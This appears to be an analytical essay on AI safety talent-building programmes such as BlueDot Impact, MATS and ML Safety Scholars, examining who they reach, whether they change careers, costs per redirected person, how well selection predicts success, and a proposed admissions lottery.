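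Woodside lists the countries of 62 graduates of ML Safety Scholars. Just over half were in the United States, and 50 were in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia or Ireland. None were in Africa or Latin America. Students outside the United States did not drop out significantly more often, which suggests that the imbalance arose mostly before the programme began. Among adults in open courses, background also affects who enrols more than who finishes.

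The 2025 round of AI Safety Collab reached further. Of its 234 participants with a known location, 32 lived in London, 15 in Paris and 12 in Berlin, but Moscow (10) and Bengaluru (9) each had more than New York (8). Three lived in Abuja and two each in Kigali, Bishkek and Almaty. The program recruited mainly through existing local groups and did little other publicity, so these numbers partly reflect where such groups exist. Helping people start a group in a new city may reach people in that country better than advertising there from London.

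### Language, time zones and working hours

Participants need good English to follow the readings and even better English to discuss them. BlueDot's Fast-Track courses required enough English to discuss technical topics in a group. AI Safety Montréal teaches its technical programme in English because the materials are in English, although the city is mostly French-speaking. Language may also affect who looks promising. Jones found that all the strong applications he reviewed were well written, and "strong" partly meant submitting a clearly written project. A good engineer who writes English slowly could do badly on both the application and the project.

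A live session also has to fit into everyone's day. In winter, 7 to 9 p.m. in Manila is 11 a.m. to 1 p.m. in London and 6 to 8 a.m. in New York. Someone in Manila with a day job therefore needs a group made up mostly of people in Asia, or a facilitator in Europe who works at midday. BlueDot Impact tries to match groups to people's free hours, but each person must have at least one free two-hour block, and Jones found it hard to place people who offered few hours.

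ML Safety Scholars held 16 office hours a week, spread around the clock roughly according to how many students lived in each region, so most were during the day in the Americas. Students in Asia were the least likely to report working more than 30 hours a week on the course. Woodside doesn't explain why, but less convenient office hours may have been one reason.

BlueDot's intensives have become harder to combine with work. The 2024 version took three and a half hours a day and was meant to fit around a full-time job, while the current one takes five hours a day. Shift workers and frequent travellers may struggle with the part-time version too. For the March 2024 round, BlueDot ran its course weeks from Sunday to Saturday so that people who were free only at weekends and had to miss one could join another group the weekend before or after.

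One participant's poor internet connection affects the whole group, because the others can't follow what that person is saying. Jones noticed more such problems among participants from poorer countries. In March 2024, BlueDot offered to refund participants up to £30 for a better microphone. Seven people claimed, at a total cost of £261, and the sound seemed to improve in the groups Jones checked.

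## Whether the courses change careers or attract people already on the way

Getting people to finish a course is only useful if some of them go on to do work they would not otherwise have done. BlueDot Impact has published one detailed follow-up, on the alignment course it ran in early 2022. It received 450 applications and offered 342 places. It estimates that 18 of the 342 people it accepted were already working on AI safety at the time, and that 123 were doing so roughly full-time two years later.

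### Tracing the class of 2022

BlueDot used people's CVs or LinkedIn profiles, and what they had written about their experience and plans, to find out what they were doing at the start. For the later figure, staff searched LinkedIn, personal websites and blogs for signs of work motivated by AI safety, and surveyed alumni in January 2024. The 18 people are 5% of the 342, and the 123 are 36%, though BlueDot gives 37%.

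BlueDot counted everyone it had offered a place, so the result isn't inflated by leaving out dropouts. It presumably counted people it could not find as working elsewhere, so the true number may be higher than 123. However, BlueDot both ran the course and decided whose work counted. It calls the 123 "graduates", but it kept no proper attendance records in 2022, so some may barely have taken part.

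Other attempts to trace careers leave more people out. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay looked up 647 alumni of nine research and policy fellowships and found that about 80% still worked in AI safety. He could include only people who mentioned the fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who have left the field have less reason to mention it. He also judged by eye who worked in AI safety, and calls the result a rough indication.

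If nobody had left the field, 105 more people were working in it than before the course. Of these, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans for doing so. BlueDot credits the course with helping them find good roles sooner and do better in them. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plan. BlueDot compared those plans with what the 20 did next and with the survey answers, and concluded that most of them would not be in the field without the course, though its summary says this of all 20.

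These judgements could be wrong in either direction. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the course and the survey, and someone with no career plan that January might have become interested in AI safety anyway. People also tend to be generous when asked whether a free course helped them. But applicants to an alignment course have a reason to sound keen, so some of the 85 may have been less decided than they claimed, and the course may have changed their direction too.

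A career change is hard to credit to one cause, even when the person describes the whole path. A commenter on *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines*, a 2026 forum post, had been vaguely aware of AI safety for years and became serious about it after seeing a job advertisement on LinkedIn. A former classmate who worked for the employer encouraged him to apply and sent him links to career advice. After the employer rejected him, he followed the links and eventually took a BlueDot intensive. He thinks he would probably have done none of this without the classmate. If he now finds a job in the field, BlueDot could reasonably count him as a graduate who changed career, even though the advertisement and the classmate influenced him before he took the course.

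### The cost of each additional person

BlueDot put the cost of the 2022 course at roughly £440 per student, so the 342 places cost about £150,000 in total. The cost per additional person depends on how many of the 105 people one credits to the course.

| People who entered because of the course | Cost per person |
|---|---|
| All 105 | about £1,400 |
| The 20 who changed direction | about £7,500 |
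| 10 | about £15,000 |
| 5 | about £30,000 |

The £1,400 figure is far too low, since 85 of the 105 already wanted to enter the field. The £7,500 figure is more reasonable, but it leaves out the benefit of helping those 85 start sooner. If each of them started six months earlier, the course added about 42 years of work at a cost of £3,500 per year, even if it changed nobody's choice of career. BlueDot does not estimate how much time the course saved them.

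Even the last row is not expensive for this field. MATS, a 12-week research fellowship in Berkeley and London, pays each fellow $1,250 a week and provides another $2,000 a week for computing, according to cleverhack. That comes to $39,000 (roughly £30,000) per fellow, before housing and staff. The introductory course could therefore be good value even if it redirected only five people out of 342. However, many of those five would then need a fellowship too, and the £440 does not cover that or the participants' own time.

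These figures may not hold for a larger, less committed intake. If a course cost £550 a place and redirected 1% of participants instead of 6%, each redirected person would cost £55,000.

### A field that was already growing

The field was hiring quickly during those two years. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. If the field grew by the same percentage each year, it would have added nearly 400 people in those two years, and BlueDot's 105 would be more than a quarter of them.

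That share is rough. The estimates come from one person's reading of team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. The 2022 figure used a shorter list of organisations, which exaggerates the growth. Citing past revisions, a commenter argued that the true present total might be one and a half to two times the estimate. BlueDot may also have counted independent researchers who would not appear in a list of organisations' staff.

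Still, a large share of the people who entered the field had apparently taken this one course. It may have changed many careers, or it may have become the usual first step for people who were already heading into the field. Either could also explain the number of BlueDot alumni at Anthropic or the UK AI Security Institute.

BlueDot could learn more by finding out how many of the 108 applicants it turned down in 2022 now work on AI safety. The course would look more important if 5% of them do than if 25% do. The rejected applicants would still differ from those accepted, because BlueDot chose the applicants it thought most promising, but the search would take only a few days.

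### One graduate in four

BlueDot Impact now advertises that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months". Its home page does not define "impactful roles" or explain how BlueDot counted them.

The percentage leaves out everyone who started a course but did not graduate. Suppose BlueDot admits 1,000 people, 700 graduate and 175 of those find impactful roles. That is 25% of graduates but 17.5% of those admitted, and if 2,000 people applied, it is under 9% of applicants. A researcher who moves from one AI safety job to another may also count as landing a role. So might someone who receives one of BlueDot's career transition grants of $20,000 to $200,000, though the money may have mattered more than the course.

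The 25% is roughly consistent with an earlier claim by BlueDot Impact, which said in a 2025 job advertisement that it had trained about 5,000 people and that about 1,000 graduates worked in high-impact jobs. That is 20% of everyone trained, or 25% if 4,000 of them graduated. But this count has no six-month limit and may include people who had such jobs before they enrolled.

The 25% figure can't refer only to full-time work on AI safety across all of BlueDot's alumni. A quarter of 10,000 is 2,500, which is more than BlueDot's estimate of everyone doing such work. The claim may cover only recent rounds, or "impactful" may include biosecurity and a wide range of policy jobs. Either would be legitimate, but a donor comparing the 25% with the 36% from 2022 would be comparing different jobs, starting groups and lengths of time.

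BlueDot Impact also says it places its "highest-potential" people in jobs. This makes sense for an organisation with a small staff, because employers will listen to its recommendations only if they are good. But it adds another selection effect to any placement rate.

### What applications can predict

Most providers with more applicants than places try to admit the people who will benefit or achieve the most. BlueDot's application scores did not predict attendance in its March 2024 round. An older Yale University study found a similar result for involvement after a course.

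Yale's effective altruism group, part of a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, ran a selective introductory fellowship. Organisers interviewed applicants, scored them from one to five on several criteria and admitted about the top 15. They began to doubt the scores when several people who had barely got in became some of the most active members. *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* compares the interview rankings of four groups of fellows from 2019 and 2020 with how involved they later became. The involvement ranking ran from president of Yale EA down to people who dropped out and never came back.

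The correlations were −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07, where 1 would mean that interviewers had ranked everyone perfectly and 0 that their rankings were no better than chance. However, each group had at most 17 people, so the estimates are very imprecise. For the group with a correlation of 0.10, the plausible range runs from −0.37 to 0.69, so the interviews could have been useless or quite good.

Commenters also objected that the study covers only people who did well enough in the interview to get in, a problem statisticians call range restriction. One commenter compared this with professional basketball, where taller players don't earn much more than shorter ones, although teams are right to look for tall players. The organisers replied that they had admitted most of the people they interviewed in the two spring rounds, so the objection applies less to those rounds. They could not check the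 people they had rejected, because they knew of only about three who later became involved, and those had all reapplied and completed the fellowship.

MATS has more applicants and more detailed applications. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme, and it made about 120 offers. MATS (2026) reviewed its selection methods and found that a standard coding test predicted who got in but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings of the fellows. The result was similar in three successive rounds, and MATS recommends giving the test less weight or dropping it.

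MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that everything measured in the application, taken together, explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in three rounds, each with between 55 and 67 fellows. MATS summarises this as at most about 25%, although two of the three figures are higher. Some of the fit is probably chance, because a model with many variables will always appear to explain some of the variation in a group of around 60 people. Range restriction, on the other hand, lowers the figures, because all of these fellows had already been selected over hundreds of other applicants.

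MATS concludes that it can identify applicants who are unlikely to succeed, but that ranking those near the top is "largely guesswork". Its overall application score helped predict whom mentors would choose. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports that when a final-stage applicant whom a mentor wanted was paired with one whom no mentor wanted, the first had the higher score 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But mentors saw much of the same information that went into the score, so the 68% figure partly reflects agreement between two readings of the same application.

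The average mentor rating also hardly changed over four rounds, although MATS changed how it selected people. MATS thinks the quality of its fellows depends more on who applies than on how it ranks applicants. If that is also true of introductory courses, an hour spent reaching suitable people who have never heard of alignment may achieve more than an hour spent comparing applications.

### Selective and open admission

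Yale's organisers were selective for several reasons. Half-interested participants can lower everyone's expectations about attendance and reading. People who know that someone else wanted their place may take it more seriously. A small group also forms closer friendships, gets more attention from the organisers and needs only a few good facilitators.

After seeing their results, the organisers kept the interview but planned to admit everyone who completed the application, turned up, could commit the time and was not plainly hostile to the ideas. They thought warning people about the workload and letting them postpone would deter most of those who would have dropped out. Six former fellows volunteered to facilitate, which made room for 30 people. If more people qualified, the rest would be guaranteed a place later.

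Lens Academy goes further and has no application. The main argument for this is the harm done by rejecting the wrong person. If scores are close to useless for choosing among plausible applicants, a provider that rejects half of them loses about half of its best future graduates. Some will find another way in, but others will take the rejection as a sign that they aren't wanted in the field.

Selection can also favour people whom the course changes least. Suppose that of 100 applicants with firm plans, 30 would enter the field without the course and 34 with it, while of 100 undecided applicants, two would enter without it and ten with it. A provider would have a placement rate of 34% if it admitted the first group and 10% if it admitted the second, but the course would add only four people to the field from the first group and eight from the second. A provider that judges itself by its placement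 rate therefore has a reason to admit the applicants whose careers it would change least.

One of Yale's commenters pointed out that long application forms have a similar effect, because the people who complete them would often have become involved anyway. Another commenter, who recruited volunteers in Israel, added that capable people are often busy and won't read 20 articles about something they aren't yet sure they care about. This is a concern for any alignment provider that wants experienced security engineers.

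The case for selection is much stronger in supervised research, where a place can cost tens of thousands of dollars and takes up a researcher's time. It is also stronger when employers use admission as a signal, since they learn less from a certificate that anyone can get. For a five-week introductory course, a low bar seems better than a detailed ranking. Staff could exclude people who have misunderstood the subject or can't attend, then fill the places from the rest by lottery. This would now save little staff time, because software does most of the work of assessing applications, which took two BlueDot employees two weeks in 2022.

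### A lottery among borderline applicants

A lottery would also provide the evidence that all of these follow-ups lack, because the people who lost it would show what happens without the course. A provider could run one as follows.

1. Staff admit the applicants they are sure about, reject those who clearly don't fit, and put the rest in a pool. The application form tells everyone that chance may decide some places.
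2. Software draws half of the pool at random and offers them places.
3. A year later, and again after two years, someone who doesn't know who won looks up everyone in the pool, using the same public sources and the same written definition of an AI safety job.
4. The provider compares everyone it offered a place with everyone it didn't, including winners who never attended.

If 5% of the losers and 10% of the winners were working in the field, the course would have doubled entry. The provider would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If each monthly round had 100 borderline applicants, 50 would go into each group, so nine rounds would be enough. At 15 minutes a person, each search covering all 860 people would take about 215 hours.

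BlueDot believes it achieved a rise of close to five percentage points in 2022, when the 20 redirected people made up 6% of those admitted. But a lottery among similar applicants would have needed about 1,000 people in each group to detect this. By BlueDot's account, about 30% of them would have entered the field anyway, and a rise from 30% to 36% is harder to detect than one from 5% to 10%.

Some losers would join a local group or another provider's course, and some winners would not turn up. If a fifth of each group did so, a true effect of five points would appear as three, and the provider would need over 1,000 people per group to detect it. The smaller figure would still be useful to a donor, who wants to know what this course adds when others are already available. The provider should ask losers not to reapply for a year, or guarantee them a place after that, and count them as losers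 either way.

The result would apply only to borderline applicants. One of Yale's commenters suggested choosing people at random across the whole range of scores, which would also show whether the scores identify those who benefit most. A provider could still favour stronger applicants by offering places at random to 90% of the top group, 50% of the middle group and 20% of the rest. Georgia Tech's method of comparing people just above and below a cut-off avoids a lottery but needs more applicants for the same precision.

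A provider already turns people away using scores that barely predict anything among applicants near the cutoff, so it has less reason to be uneasy about letting chance decide who gets to work on a problem it considers urgent. If it has room for everyone, it could instead randomly decide who starts now and who starts in six months. That would test whether the course speeds up entry into the field, as BlueDot believes its course did for 85 people in 2022.

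### Mentors and employers

Even a successful lottery would measure only what happens to the participants. If a BlueDot graduate fills an organisation's only vacancy instead of someone else, the course has changed two careers, but the field is no larger. Hiring a graduate benefits the field only if they are better at the job than the person who would otherwise have been hired, or if the vacancy would have stayed empty.

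A commenter on the 2026 overview described 300 to 500 people applying for a single position, many of them about equally capable. *AIS Hiring Snapshot*, which analysed advertised jobs at eight AI safety organisations, found that 6% were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had explicitly senior titles. Organisations often fill senior posts through personal contacts without advertising them, so the true share of jobs open to beginners may be even lower.

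MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that the main constraint was a lack of senior researchers to supervise newcomers. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few people well, so organisations hire those who need little supervision. They most trust recommendations from people they know who have worked with the candidate. A facilitator who has led five discussions can't provide that, but a fellowship can after three months of joint work.

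In another set of interviews, more than ten hiring managers told BlueDot that they wanted people who could lead work independently and who cared about AI risk, but that years of experience in AI safety were not necessary. BlueDot Impact's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* describes lack of context as the biggest barrier for capable people from outside the field, and BlueDot's own course as a strong signal of motivation. BlueDot has an interest in that conclusion, but a survey by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours supports it. *Survey results* reports that the 38 respondents, who ran leading organisations in the field, mentioned BlueDot's courses more than any other programme as a way to prepare. Barnes (2025), in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, adds that several respondents thought such a course could give talented people, or those with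 one to three years of relevant experience, enough background for any job except technical research.

Employers in that survey had trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who understood AI. A five-week course can't train someone to be a chief of staff, but it can introduce the field to someone who already does that job elsewhere. Such a person is more likely to fill a vacancy that would otherwise stay open, so they add more to the field than another recent graduate competing for a junior research post.

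Some of a course's value may come from its reputation. In MATS's 2025 alumni survey, 32 respondents said the programme had helped by improving their skills, 30 by strengthening their CV, 24 through professional connections and 21 through a mentor's reference. MATS treats the results as an upper limit on its impact, because successful alumni were more likely to answer. If a stronger CV only gets someone a job ahead of an equally good candidate, the field gains nothing.

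To reach BlueDot's target of 100,000 people by 2030, the field, which has 2,000 people now, would have to multiply by about 2.7 every year. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that it has grown 21% a year in technical work and about 30% in non-technical work. At 30% a year, 2,000 people would become about 5,700 in four years. Courses can't close that gap unless governments, companies and donors also create tens of thousands of jobs.

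### Auditors and automated research

A new source of jobs appeared in December 2026, when SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies must also set up internal teams to monitor the safety of their models, but they face no penalty for missing the deadline, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*.

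The companies agreed to a deadline four weeks away, and BlueDot's part-time introductory course takes five weeks, so the first contracts will go to firms that already have staff. If each company's audit employed 20 people, that would be 120 jobs, a useful number but tiny next to 100,000. Demand would grow much more if the law required outside audits or if they spread to smaller developers. Audit firms would then need people who know how to examine a company's controls and could learn about AI risk on the job, and a 25-hour course might suit those people well.

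AI systems now do some alignment research, which makes the demand for junior researchers harder to predict. People interviewed by MATS in late 2025 already thought automation was raising the standard for new staff. Experienced engineers noticed when AI-written code was badly designed, while beginners often accepted it. Organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people for technical work and more people who could choose good research questions, check AI output or deal with governments. Models have become much more capable since those interviews, so the change may come sooner. If these employers are right, introductory courses will most help people who already have a profession, and students hoping to start in a junior research job will find fewer openings.
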